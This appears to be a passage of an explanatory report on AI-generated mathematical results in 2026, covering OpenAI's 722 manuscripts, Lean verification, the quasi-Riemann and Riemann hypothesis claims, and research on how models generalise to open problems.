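Developers' claims of novelty need checking, though. In August, OpenAI published ten further results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* and initially claimed that no one had made progress on the problems' main results for at least a decade. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting proofs used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

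### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, written by an unreleased model, on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics and theoretical computer science. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes them as a broad range of new results.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reviews OpenAI's claims about its release of mathematical results. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the problems in the release and solutions to special cases of another 27%. The release covers roughly one in eleven of the 4,000 or so problems OpenAI gave the model. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate would cost between $100 and $1,000. Only ten of the proofs came with the prompts used, so outsiders can't check how much help the model had with the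 others.

About 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof. For the rest, readers depended on OpenAI's own checks, and *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes the release's warning that some of these results "could have issues". OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. Retraction Watch reported that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and that the other two relied on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the three withdrawn manuscripts belonged to a group without Lean proofs.

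A Lean proof removes doubt about the steps, but someone still has to translate the problem's statement into Lean, and a small slip can change its meaning. In Lean's main library, for example, dividing by zero gives zero, so "x divided by x is 1 for every number x" is false there. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

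Even a correct proof may be hard to learn from. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a mathematician who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

### What outsiders have confirmed

Mathematicians have most closely examined a result about the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. All the zeros still in question have a real part between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that this real part is always ½. Before October, nobody could rule out zeros in any vertical strip of this region, however narrow. OpenAI's model proved that none of these zeros has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none has a real part below 1/8, so the proof excludes a quarter of the region.

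Roberts reports in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* that Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, said anyone who proved this would get "an instant Fields Medal". There is strong evidence that the proof is correct. Its Lean statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the zeta function, and an outside programmer has repeated the check. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have also worked through the proof. In *An experimental AI-math challenge*, Tao (2026) links to his sketch of how to rule out one important kind of zero.

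This proof also combines new and existing methods. It introduces a new sieve (a tool for counting numbers such as primes), but Leech and colleagues report that the manuscript describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. OpenAI says the result did not come from its standard procedure, so the three-hour average probably doesn't apply to it.

Other claims are less settled:

- **Navier–Stokes.** In September OpenAI claimed to have solved this million-dollar problem about the flow of fluids. A team led by Anders Hansen found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the argument in the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.
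- **Exponential Time Hypothesis.** On 26 October OpenAI announced a disproof of this assumption about how fast any algorithm can solve certain logic problems, with a public Lean proof. The experts examining it include two of the people who proposed the hypothesis. They stress that their involvement doesn't certify the result, as SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports.
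- **Yang–Mills theory.** OpenAI also announced a 1,147-page proof that this theory from physics is mathematically sound, but it has shown the proof only to a committee of five physicists. Nobody else can confirm or reject it yet.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He released 17 million lines of Lean code instead of an ordinary paper. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* says that a day later independent mathematicians reported that several proof-checking programs had accepted every step. Mathematicians are also examining a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI.

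Nine days after Alpöge's announcement, Axiom Math's *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (2026) extended his method to a larger family of functions. Its Lean proof takes three published theorems as given. Because Alpöge worked with Claude, his result is weaker evidence about what a model can do alone than Astra's solutions to the Erdős problems, which it found without guidance.

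### Is an unsolved problem out-of-distribution?

A problem is sometimes called unsolved only because the person listing it doesn't know of the solution. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that GPT-5 had found already published solutions that Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős Problems website, had missed.

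Models are less likely to have seen proofs of the 68 conjectures in training. Nobody knew of a proof of any of them in August 2026, and the latest published knowledge cutoff among the models Epoch had tested by late October was June. Bloom also tried to avoid problems that had stayed open only because few people had worked on them. Many of the Erdős problems that AI had solved earlier were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to well-known techniques.

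Although an open problem has no known solution, training texts contain its definitions, the rules of logic, earlier partial results and the common methods of proof. Of the four kinds of novelty, an open problem mostly involves new combinations and greater length. It seldom involves a new rule, since a valid step in one proof is valid in any other. The Erdős–Sós proof, for example, used only familiar techniques, and the difficulty was finding the right way to use them.

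In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) studied how models use familiar procedures on new problems. For two language models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, they estimated how much each document in a 2.5-billion-token sample of the models' training data had influenced particular answers. Some questions asked for facts, and others needed simple mathematics, such as finding the slope of a line through two points.

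For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and different questions relied on mostly different documents. For mathematical questions, the most influential documents usually contained neither the final answer nor the answers to the intermediate steps. The same documents tended to influence many questions of one type, and they often demonstrated a method with a formula or code, which can help with new cases in the way that a page explaining how to find a slope can help with any two points.

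This is consistent with models learning procedures from text and applying them to new numbers, and it is evidence against the idea that they only retrieve stored answers. The evidence is limited because the method only approximates a document's influence and the researchers searched a small part of the training data. Finding a slope also takes one known procedure, while solving an open problem may take many, in an order nobody has tried.

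*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of computer-generated mathematics problems, separates these levels of difficulty by testing three kinds of generalisation: harder instances of a familiar problem, new combinations of skills learned separately, and problems that need a new strategy. For example, someone who has practised adding ten numbers in sequence can add the numbers from 1 to 100 the same way, which is a harder instance of a familiar problem. Noticing that the numbers form 50 pairs that each add up to 101 is a new strategy.

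The researchers fine-tuned Qwen-series models for each kind of test. Training notably improved performance on harder instances, but it helped only to a limited extent with new combinations and little or not at all with new strategies. The researchers also tested leading models of the time without this training, and these models became much less accurate as problems grew more complex.

OMEGA was published before any of the models that solved these Erdős problems existed, so it can't show a limit on models in late 2026. The unit-distance result looks more like a new strategy than a harder instance. But OMEGA's ordering still seems right for the open problems. Most documented successes combine known methods, and it is hard to find one that clearly doesn't.

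### Why proofs suit trained models

These results count against the broader claim that a model trained mostly on text can't go beyond what its training texts contain. They don't count against the missing-content explanation, because text can state a mathematical problem completely.

Reliable checking is a second advantage, because it lets a model fail many times and still be useful. If a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt, it has about a 95% chance of producing at least one correct proof in 300 attempts, and a perfect checker will discard the wrong ones. A human reader who wrongly accepts 5% of the bad proofs would accept about three correct proofs and fifteen wrong ones, with no easy way to tell them apart.

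Filtering also affects how to interpret the results. OpenAI's list of full and partial results on 372 problems shows what a model can do on some problems, but the model's success rate on unfamiliar problems depends on the thousands of others it tried. The Erdős benchmark is better evidence of reliability, because Adamczewski and Bloom fixed the problems and the budget before they knew which problems Astra would solve.

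Checking can help during training too, because reinforcement learning can reward a model for a verified proof even when there is no human solution to copy. Developers can then train a model on far more problems than mathematicians have written up, which is the remedy that follows from the coverage explanation. It is unknown how much OpenAI did this for its internal model, although OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* says the model's training began on 28 August, less than six weeks before the release.

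Packing a suitcase lacks two advantages that these mathematical problems have. Nobody can write down everything that matters about packing the bowl and the jumper, and a traveller can't test 300 ways of packing and keep one that works. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that a model could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

### Research without a proof checker

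The Erdős problems were already stated precisely, and a program could check whether an answer was right. But much of research consists of finding the question to ask. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that working out what the crucial intermediate results should be is often much harder than proving them.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested models on this less defined kind of work. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from two papers for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

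These are only two case studies, and the judges may have been hard to satisfy because they had their own answers to the same questions. The agents were also older than the models that produced the autumn's mathematical results. Even so, the contrast fits the idea that mathematics suits models in large part because results can be checked. An agent can run an experiment and see whether the code works, but no program can check whether the experiment answers the research question.
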